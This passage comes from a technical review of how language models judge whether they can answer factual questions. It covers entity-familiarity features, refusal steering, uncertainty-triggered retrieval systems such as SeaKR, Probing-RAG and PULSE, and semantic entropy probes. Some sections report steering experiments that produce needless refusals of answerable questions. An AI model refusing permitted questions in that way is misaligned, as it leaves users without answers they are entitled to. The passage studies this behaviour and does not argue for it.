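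Their first example is a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the first token of the apology, so what follows happened before the user saw any text:

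1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features. This happens for chat prompts in general, so the model tends to decline unless something prevents it.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, the model answers because recognising the name stops a refusal that had already begun.

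The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned them down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified". However, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the Jordan question, and most effects appeared only when the researchers changed features by much more than their normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

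### Strong steering and ordinary values

Both groups pushed features far beyond their usual strengths. This shows that changing those features can change whether the model refuses, but a large enough change might work through connections that the model doesn't use when it answers normally. Che and Li tested this possibility on the two Gemma features.

They first reproduced the steering result. On 400 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature raised refusals from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, but only at the name's last token. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Using the extreme value from the steering experiment at the same token raised refusals by 12 points.

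In a second test, they paired questions about known names with questions about unknown ones. The model declined the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from an unknown name to its known partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the known-name feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

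These results are evidence against the single features more than against recognition itself. Che and Li also computed a direction from the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names, the same method Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used to build their correctness direction. In Llama, copying a name's position along this direction reproduced 89% of the gap in refusals, but the reverse copy removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. A refusal may depend on several signals that can replace one another, so that adding one is enough to cause it but removing one doesn't prevent it.

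In another of their tests, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a familiar name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the familiar name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the strength of the known-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The feature responds to familiar names, but raising it to its level for the familiar name does not give the model access to the facts.

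A replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found that steering still worked when the stored fact was wrong. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The interventions show that these directions can cause a model to answer or decline, but not that its answers are likely to be correct.

### A familiar name and an unknown fact

Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which recognition leads to a false answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

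For Batson's name, the "known answer" features were inactive, so the "can't answer" features produced a refusal. Karpathy's name activated several of the same features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model then guessed a title that fitted his field. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, it declined. The model apparently recognised Karpathy without being able to recall a paper of his, and recognising him was enough to suppress the refusal.

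People make a similar mistake. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) had participants practise arithmetic problems, some of them many times. For each problem, participants quickly judged whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. When a problem combined familiar numbers with a different operation, they still tended to think they could recall the answer, although they had never learned it. Reder and Ritter concluded that the early feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the question's terms, not from partly retrieving the answer.

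Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used word pairs to separate the effect of a familiar cue from that of an easily recalled answer. Showing people the cue word in advance raised their confidence that they would know its partner, but did not improve recall. Having them generate the partner improved recall without raising their confidence. In a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, seeing the answer in advance also raised confidence, so the separation was less clear. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that familiarity acts first, and that the amount of information that comes to mind matters only if the question seems familiar enough to prompt a search of memory.

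People and models make similar errors, but this doesn't mean that they share a mechanism. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, do show that a model's judgement about whether it can answer can differ from what it knows. They measured this judgement in seven models before any answer, using a yes-or-no score like Chen and colleagues' P(Yes). After fine-tuning on new facts, all seven models answered more accurately, but in six the judgement became worse at predicting which answers were right. For one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 12 points while the judgement's AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Retraining the judgement after the update restored its performance.

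*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured recognition and accuracy on the same names in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. The questions asked who a person was, and the names included 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka used a probe on the prefill state to try to tell the two groups apart, then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another model grade them. Under the lenient standard, an answer could leave out facts but could not invent important achievements, and an athlete counted as correct only if all five answers passed.

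| Model size | Famous or invented name (AUROC) | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated the names almost perfectly but rarely described the famous athletes without error. A common mistake was to identify someone correctly but add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Probes for correctness gave inconsistent results on the famous names alone. The best reached 0.929, but the descriptions of only nine athletes had failed in that comparison.

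Recent commercial models show a milder version of this gap. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on public figures, judging the models by their visible answers. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the figures, but gave the right country of residence for only 87% to 88% of those. When a name was slightly altered, they took it for the real person's in 66% to 95% of cases. That can help when a user has mistyped a name, but it is a mistake when the altered name belongs to someone else.

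Ferrando and colleagues then looked for a signal closer to correctness in the tokens at the end of the prompt, rather than in the name. They left out refusals and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was under investigation. The model's internal states therefore contain some information about likely errors, but this signal is weaker than the one for familiar names. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a feature for refusing but no comparable one for wrong answers.

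### Recognising a name without declining

A model can also carry the recognition signal without acting on it. Across 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But under the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B consistently declined to answer about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

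In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a direction from unfamiliar to familiar names. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often garbled the text. The steering acted at every position, including the tokens of the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the signal that exists before the model answers. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same names used to build it.

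Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. Without steering, it declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about real cities. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models in the study never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though a probe on their prefill states separated real names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.859 to 0.934. The probe may have relied partly on spelling, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.786. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that some models usually declined when they did not recognise a name, while others always produced a confident biography.

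An external signal can trigger a refusal in models that never decline on their own. Brzezinka tested the familiarity probe for this purpose, scoring each question before the model answered. The probe predicted wrong answers about real names with an AUROC of 0.764 for Bielik, compared with 0.805 for semantic entropy, which needed five draft answers. For Qwen3 the probe scored 0.914, but that estimate is imprecise because the model answered only 7 of 240 questions correctly. Even if Qwen3 declined questions about the least familiar names, most of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

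Developers could instead strengthen the model's own tendency to decline. *Dr. No* (2026) does this by steering sparse-autoencoder features in models that answer questions about images. It compares steering with telling the models not to guess, and reports that this instruction made them refuse more unanswerable questions but also more answerable ones. Steering can also cause needless refusals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Joad and colleagues, who found separate directions for several kinds of refusal, but steering with any of them produced a similar rise in needless refusals.

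When the system can search, a familiarity trigger has the further limitation that it can confuse obscure real names with invented ones. In the Bielik study, the signal separated these two groups with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82, much less well than it separated famous names from invented ones. Both groups look unfamiliar, so both would trigger a search or a refusal. Searching could help with an obscure athlete, about whom documents may well exist, but for an invented one it can at best show that no record exists.

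## Searching on the evidence of draft answers: SeaKR and Probing-RAG

A model may recognise the name in a question and still be unable to answer it correctly. Several retrieval systems check for this by having the model draft an answer and measuring the uncertainty in the draft. They then either keep the draft or fetch documents and have the model write it again.

Earlier systems of this kind, such as FLARE and DRAGIN, search when the draft contains low-probability tokens, and DRAGIN also uses attention weights to write its query. But a low probability may mean that the model is unsure of a fact or only that it could have phrased the sentence in several ways.

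### SeaKR: comparing twenty drafts

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SEAKR*, tried to get around this ambiguity by comparing the hidden states of several drafts. Their system, SeaKR, answers a question through a chain of short reasoning sentences. For each sentence it does the following:

1. The model receives the question and the reasoning so far, and drafts the next sentence 20 times with random sampling.
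2. From each draft, the system takes the middle-layer hidden state at the end-of-sequence token that closes it.
3. The system computes an uncertainty score from how much the 20 hidden states differ.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system searches. Its query is a drafted sentence with the low-probability tokens removed.
5. The system tries each of the top three passages in the prompt, measures the uncertainty again, and keeps the passage that gives the lowest score. The model then writes the sentence with that passage in view.

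If the score is below the threshold, the model writes the sentence without searching. When the reasoning is complete, the system produces two final answers, one directly from the reasoning sentences and one by reasoning again over all the passages it kept. It returns the answer with the lower uncertainty score.

The score in step 3 comes from a Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between every pair of vectors. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, *c*, so the matrix and its determinant are

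*G* = [[1, *c*], [*c*, 1]],  det *G* = 1 − *c*²

The determinant is about 0.02 when two drafts lead to nearly the same hidden state (*c* = 0.99), and 0.91 when their hidden states point in quite different directions (*c* = 0.3). It equals the squared area of the parallelogram with the two vectors as sides, which shrinks to zero as the vectors align. For 20 vectors, it is the squared volume of the corresponding 20-dimensional shape.

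This volume drops to zero if any two of the 20 hidden states are identical, even if the other 18 are different. SeaKR therefore uses a regularised Gram matrix, which is usually made by adding a small constant *α* to each entry on the diagonal. Two identical unit vectors then give (1 + *α*)² − 1, which is small but above zero, so a repeated draft lowers the score, but disagreement among the rest still affects it. The determinant of such a matrix is always positive, while the scores that Yao and colleagues publish are negative, so they are evidently on a logarithmic scale. The threshold is about −6, and a score of −4.4 indicates more disagreement than one of −6.1.

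One example is the question of who lived longer, the film-maker Alejandro Jodorowsky or the director Philip Saville. After the system had found Saville's dates, the model drafted a sentence saying that Jodorowsky was born on 7 July 1929. The score was −4.4, so the system searched. The search engine's top passage, about the funding of a film, left the score almost unchanged at −4.37. The second passage gave the correct birth date, 17 February 1929, and lowered the score to −4.91, so the system chose it.

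Even with the right passage, the score stayed well above −6, so the model was still uncertain by the standard that triggered the search. SeaKR uses this second measurement only to rank passages and has no rule for declining to answer when uncertainty remains high.

SeaKR has the model write 20 drafts of each sentence before deciding whether to retrieve, although Yao and colleagues describe that decision as coming before the sentence is generated. Scoring three passages the same way takes another 60 drafts. The drafts are short and can be generated in parallel, which limits the delay but not the computation.

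The score also measures agreement among the drafts, not correctness. A model that has learned a false birth date may write it in all 20 drafts, and the determinant will then be small.

### What SeaKR gained, and from which part

Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023, with Wikipedia as the document collection. They report F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each question requires combining several facts, SeaKR scored 36.0 and DRAGIN, the best of the alternatives, scored 30.0. The scores were 39.7 and 34.2 on HotpotQA, and 23.5 and 22.9 on IIRC, which involves a lot of arithmetic.

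SeaKR's results on simpler questions were mixed. It led DRAGIN by 36.5 to 28.7 on SQuAD, but only by 63.1 to 62.3 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions it scored 35.5, behind Self-RAG at 40.2. Self-RAG is a model fine-tuned to emit a special token when it needs documents, and its training data was modelled on Natural Questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was unlike that data, Self-RAG scored only 19.6.

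These scores are now mainly of historical interest. When Yao and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, SeaKR's F1 on a sample from 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 37.8 to 48.1, a larger gain than SeaKR's improvement over DRAGIN.

Their ablation is more useful in the long term. They removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and measured F1 on 500 questions from each dataset.

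| Version of SeaKR | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Searches at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Takes the search engine's top passage | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Answers only from the reasoning sentences | 35.9 | 36.3 | – |
| Answers only from the collected passages | 37.0 | 37.2 | – |
| Uses entropy from token probabilities as its score | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
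| Asks the model whether it knows enough | 33.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 |

Searching at every step lowered scores by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Taking the top passage instead of the one that most reduced uncertainty lowered them by 1.1 to 2.8 points, a larger drop on all three datasets. So the uncertainty score helped more in choosing documents than in deciding when to search. This fits the earlier distinction between *p*, the probability of success without documents, and *q*, the probability of success with them. The trigger uses the model's state without documents, which reflects only *p*. The ranking step uses its state with a particular passage in the prompt, which comes closer to measuring *q*.

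The ablation also indicates how much the hidden states themselves contributed. When the researchers replaced the determinant with an entropy score from token probabilities, F1 fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. With 500 questions, differences this small could partly be chance, although F1 fell in every comparison.

### Probing-RAG: classifying a single draft

Measuring disagreement among drafts requires many drafts but no training. *Probing-RAG* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a classifier in advance and then needs only one draft at each decision.

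The model first writes a short piece of reasoning and then an answer. The system averages the hidden states across all the tokens of this text, which gives one vector per layer. It leaves out the tokens of the question, although the hidden states of the draft carry information from them. In their main experiments, Baek and colleagues used the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which has 18 layers, and read every second layer from the sixth onwards. They skipped the early layers because previous work had found that these mostly hold low-level information.

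Each of these layers has its own probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one in favour of searching and one against. The probes take up about 5 megabytes. The system adds up the outputs across layers and searches if

*s*(search) + *θ* > *s*(stop)

where *θ* is an adjustable threshold. A higher *θ* leads to more searches. The query combines the question with the draft rationale and answer. The model then writes a new draft with the retrieved passages in its prompt, and the probes score that draft in turn. The cycle repeats until the probes favour stopping or the system reaches a limit on the number of searches. Like SeaKR, the system always ends with an answer.

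To make training data, Baek and colleagues had the model answer questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, once without documents and once with them. They labelled a draft "no search needed" if its answer was correct and "search needed" if it was wrong. The final set had 26,060 examples, half of them correct. Training on only 1,000 examples gave an average accuracy of 34.5%, compared with 35.8% for the full set.

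The researchers argue that using both versions helps the probes learn when retrieval improves an answer. The labels do not measure this directly, because each depends on a single draft rather than a comparison of the two. If the model gets a question wrong both with and without documents, both drafts are labelled "search needed", although searching did not help. The probes therefore learn to recognise wrong drafts, which amounts to estimating *p* before a search and *q* for the passages already in the prompt after one. Neither estimate is a prediction of whether a search will improve the answer.

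Baek and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions from each of five datasets, including two that were not used to train the probes. The table gives averages over the five. Adaptive-RAG, one of the baselines, uses a separate classifier that takes only the question as input and sorts it by complexity as needing no search, one search or several.

| Method | Accuracy, Gemma 2B | Exact match, Gemma 2B | Searches per question, Gemma 2B | Accuracy, Mistral 7B |
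|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 29.2% | 19.0% | 0 | 24.4% |
| Always searches once | 27.4% | 14.0% | 1 | 32.4% |
| FLARE | 21.3% | 11.8% | 2.1 | 29.9% |
| DRAGIN | 25.1% | 22.4% | 5.4 | 28.1% |
| Adaptive-RAG | 26.8% | 14.0% | 1.2 | 30.2% |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 22.8% | 0.8 | 34.7% |

Probing-RAG had the highest accuracy with both models, and with Gemma it answered 57% of the questions without searching. Its lead depends on the scoring method. The accuracy measure accepts some answers that differ from the reference wording, such as "Royal Canadian Air Force" for "Royal Canadian". By exact match, which requires the reference wording, Probing-RAG was only 0.4 points ahead of DRAGIN with Gemma, but it made about a seventh as many searches.

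Searching once for every question made Gemma slightly less accurate and Mistral much more accurate. Avoiding needless searches helps more when documents tend to confuse the model, and Probing-RAG beat always searching once by 8.4 points with Gemma but 2.3 with Mistral. Some of that lead may also come from its ability to search more than once and to include its draft answer in the query.

In their 2024 preprint, Baek and colleagues looked more closely at how documents affected Gemma's answers to questions it could already answer correctly. With Probing-RAG, 91% to 97% of these answers stayed correct, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 85% when the system always searched once. In one example, Gemma could already name Cyndi Lauper as the first singer of "True Colors", but a passage about a different song of the same name led Adaptive-RAG to answer "Kesha".

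Most of the individual probes were about 70% accurate, so they often wrongly indicated that a search was needed or that it wasn't. Asked which country Balice international airport is in, the model drafted "Croatia". The probes indicated that no search was needed, so the system gave that answer. The airport is in Poland, which the other three adaptive methods all found by searching. The best threshold also varied by dataset. Raising *θ* from −2 to 2 improved accuracy on Natural Questions from 32.3% to 38.9%, but lowered it on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 44.3% to 41.3%.

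### When the first search fails

If the probes reject a draft that already uses documents, Probing-RAG searches again with a longer query. *Skill-RAG* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this could make the search results worse. For a question about the release date of a *My Hero Academia* film, the first search returned the American release instead of the Japanese premiere. Probing-RAG then added the earlier text to its query, and the next search returned material about a Japanese rock band.

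Skill-RAG keeps the same kind of probe, which detects that something is wrong with a draft from the hidden states of its reasoning and answer tokens in the later two thirds of the layers. To choose a remedy after a failed search, Skill-RAG prompts a language model with the text of the question, the failed draft and the passages. The model can choose to reword the query, split the question into parts, search for a specific missing detail, or stop searching. In the film example, the system reworded the query to ask for the Japanese release date and found the date.

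On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Skill-RAG's average accuracy over the same five datasets was 46.8%, compared with 42.4% for Probing-RAG and 40.0% without any search. Almost all of the improvement over Probing-RAG came from the two datasets outside the probes' training data, 2WikiMultiHopQA (52.5% for Skill-RAG, 38.9% for Probing-RAG) and MuSiQue (20.0% and 13.9%). Both systems scored 65.9% on TriviaQA. Skill-RAG's average exact match was 31.0%, slightly below DRAGIN's 32.7%.

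To save computation, Wei and colleagues include the option to stop searching when further searches seem hopeless, either because the collection lacks the information or because the model cannot use it. A system could use the same judgement to decide when to abstain, but they did not test this.

### CtrlA: a confidence score for every token

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system called CtrlA that reads and changes a model's hidden states while the model is writing. It uses two directions, which they call the honesty probe and the confidence probe. To find the honesty direction, they showed the model the beginnings of many statements, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be an untruthful one. They took the difference between the two hidden states for each beginning and extracted the main direction along which these differences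 vary. For the confidence direction, they used the words "confident" and "unconfident" and a set of statements written by GPT-4.

CtrlA steers the model by adding a multiple of the honesty direction to every token's hidden state. It uses the confidence direction only to score each new token. The score is the dot product of that direction with the token's hidden state, averaged over layers and adjusted for the scores of earlier tokens. If any word that introduces new information scores below a threshold, the system searches and rewrites that stretch of text.

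This training doesn't involve checking whether the model's answers are right. The confidence direction comes from the contrast between two roles, so it may partly track a confident manner of writing. In a small test, it correctly classified 47 of 50 answerable questions and 42 of 50 unanswerable ones. Telling these groups apart is easier than detecting wrong answers to ordinary factual questions.

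With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CtrlA answered 76.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for FLARE and 62.7% for a single search before answering. Very little of this improvement can come from knowing when not to search. In a separate test that used only Wikipedia, CtrlA searched on 97.1% of the questions at its default threshold and answered 70.8% correctly. At a threshold where it searched on 99.8%, it answered 70.4% correctly. The improvement over a single search more likely comes from searching during the answer, with better queries, and then rewriting the doubtful text.

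### PULSE: checking each step of reasoning

A long answer may be wrong in only one place. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PULSE, that checks each step of a model's reasoning as soon as the model has written it. If a probe flags the step, the system searches, discards the step and has the model rewrite it with the new information. It keeps the earlier steps unchanged.

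The probe does not read the hidden states directly. For each layer, the system averages the hidden states over all the tokens in a step, which gives a vector *h*ₗ for layer *l*. It then measures how this vector changes from one layer to the next, in direction and in position:

*A*ₗ = angle(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₊₁) / angle(*h*ₛ, *h*ₑ)

*M*ₗ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₑ − *h*ₛ‖

Here *s* and *e* are the first and last layers in the chosen range. Dividing by the overall change makes the numbers describe the path between the two layers rather than the distance between its ends. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that the path was more erratic for steps containing factual errors, even among steps of similar length. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they used layers 7 to 25, which gives 18 angles and 18 distances. A small neural network turns these 36 numbers into a probability of error.

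To train it, they collected 4,348 reasoning steps from answers to 1,173 medical questions, and a GPT model labelled each step. Two graduate students checked the labels for every answer that reached a wrong conclusion and for a sample of the others. A step counts as an error if it states something false, but not if it only draws a valid conclusion from an earlier mistake. About a quarter of the steps contained an error.

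On new medical questions from the main training source, the probe had an AUROC of 0.739 for Qwen2.5 and 0.753 for Llama 3.1. On biology questions, its AUROC was 0.727 and 0.793, respectively. ReProbe, an existing method that uses the full hidden states at the last token of a step, was almost as good on the medical questions (0.735 and 0.743) but weaker on biology (0.679 and 0.741).

The researchers then used the probe to trigger searches on four sets of multiple-choice questions in medicine and biology. The table shows simple averages over the four sets for the version of PULSE that puts the retrieved information before the question. The method that searches at every step is IRCoT, an earlier system that alternates reasoning with retrieval.

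| Method | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Searches per question | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 59.3% | 0 | 57.4% | 0 |
| Searches at every step | 69.3% | 5.1 | 70.0% | 7.7 |
| DRAGIN | 61.0% | 4.0 | 58.2% | 3.0 |
| SeaKR | 64.0% | 3.0 | 61.9% | 3.8 |
| PULSE | 70.0% | 2.7 | 68.9% | 2.2 |

PULSE was about as accurate as searching at every step but made 46% fewer searches with Qwen2.5 and 72% fewer with Llama 3.1. It also did better than SeaKR without needing several drafts of each step.

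The size of these gains depends heavily on the document collection, which the researchers made for these tests. They gave GPT-5.1 each test question, its correct answer and the model's reasoning, and asked for the facts needed to support or correct each step. They then removed statements that gave away the answer, but the collection still matched the questions far better than a real one would. In one example, a child has eye lesions with a "spiculated appearance" that project into the vitreous, and the retrieved sentence describes lesions in almost the same words and names the disease. All the methods used the same collection, so the comparison between triggers is fairer than the comparison with no search.

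A control experiment separates the benefit of retrieving documents from the benefit of timing the searches. On JAMA Clinical Challenge, a set of difficult medical cases, Qwen2.5 scored 50.3% without searching. Accuracy rose to 55.3% when the system searched after randomly chosen steps, about 2.8 times per question, and to 58.8% when PULSE selected the steps, with 3.0 searches per question. About 5 points of the improvement therefore came from retrieving documents, and about 3.5 came from using the probe to time the searches.

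Zhao and colleagues also tried two public collections. On 500 of the JAMA cases, with passages from medical textbooks, every method did worse than not searching. Accuracy was 51.4% without documents, 47.6% with PULSE, 45.4% when searching at every step and 42.4% with SeaKR. The textbooks often lacked the specific facts the cases required, and loosely related passages misled the model. Accuracy fell least with PULSE, probably because it searched less often than the other methods.

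The second test used 600 questions from MedQA and searched StatPearls, a collection of medical reference articles that suited the questions better. It also used an improved search method and a filter that discarded irrelevant passages. PULSE scored 63.5% with about one search per question, compared with 61.7% without searching and 61.3% for both SeaKR and searching at every step. PULSE's lead over not searching is 11 questions out of 600, which could be chance.

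## Flagging answers after they are written

Post-hoc flagging scores a finished answer, whereas Probing-RAG and PULSE score a draft to decide whether to search. One well-known post-hoc method uses no hidden states.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might give a different answer if it ran again. They call these confabulations. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. Their method has three steps:

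1. The model answers the question ten times with random sampling. It also writes one answer with very little randomness, which is the answer to be judged.
2. A second language model groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The system compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
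3. The system estimates the probability *p* of each group and computes the entropy over the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

In the simplest version, *p* is the group's share of the ten answers. Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities but performs about the same. The simple version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

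Suppose a model answers the question about the river in Ljubljana ten times. If eight answers name the Ljubljanica and two name the Sava, the entropy is

*H* = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

If four name the Ljubljanica, three the Sava and three the Drava, it is

*H* = −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 1.09

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the answer in the first case and flag it in the second.

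The calculation doesn't depend on which group is correct. Eight answers of "Sava" and two of "Ljubljanica" would also score 0.50, and ten answers of "Sava" would score 0. Like SeaKR's score, semantic entropy therefore misses a false answer that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch errors a model makes consistently.

The grouping step can also cause false alarms. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The system put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

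The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, asking for one-sentence answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping scored 0.691. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main answer was true scored 0.698. A logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, a simplified form of the P(IK) predictor, scored 0.687. The regression had only 400 training questions per dataset, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

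Longer answers need extra steps because they contain many claims. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may cover the person's family and the other their career, without either being wrong. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies across each claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it took several extra model calls per claim.

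### Estimating the entropy from one hidden state

Computing semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as writing a single answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate it from one hidden state. For each training question, they had the model write one answer without randomness and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled the question "high" or "low". Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict this label from the hidden state. Training still requires repeated sampling, but no answers have to be marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs the model to write at most one answer per question.

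Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted from the answer state whether semantic entropy was high or low, with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse from the prefill state. This makes sense because semantic entropy measures the spread of answers a model might give to a prompt, and that spread is fixed before the model writes any of them. The researchers suggest that a system could therefore check the estimate during prefill and decline to answer before generating a token.

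Some of the highest scores may come from probes that learned mainly to recognise yes-or-no questions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes for one model did very well even in early layers. Many BioASQ questions call for a yes or no, which leaves little room for answers to differ in meaning.

Another test gives better evidence that the probes track the model's uncertainty. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages. The probe used the answer state in this test, which therefore resembles checking a new draft after a search.

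They also tested how well the probes predicted wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. On the datasets used for training, the two types performed about equally well. On new datasets, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.022 to 0.105 higher across all six combinations of model and answer length. Full semantic entropy did better than both.

Kossen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the better transfer. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states may represent it more directly than they represent correctness, which also depends on facts about the world. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that work for only one dataset, such as which subjects the model is weak in. But because an entropy probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect one would give a low uncertainty score to a wrong answer that the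 model always repeats.

### Reading the words that carry the answer

Probes trained directly to distinguish true statements from false ones might catch such errors. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported in an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, that hidden states could be used to tell whether a statement was true. They tested both statements given to the model and statements it had written itself. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), their classifier was a small neural network trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, so it could not rely on the subject matter of the test statements.

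Judging a supplied statement is a different task from checking the model's own answer. A model that has learned a fact may process a false statement about it differently from a true one, but the model's own mistakes often concern facts it never learned or learned wrongly.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied errors in models' own answers and found that how well a probe detects them depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. They call such words the exact answer tokens. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first row uses only the lowest token score within the exact answer, without hidden states.

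| Source of the score | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, mathematics | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

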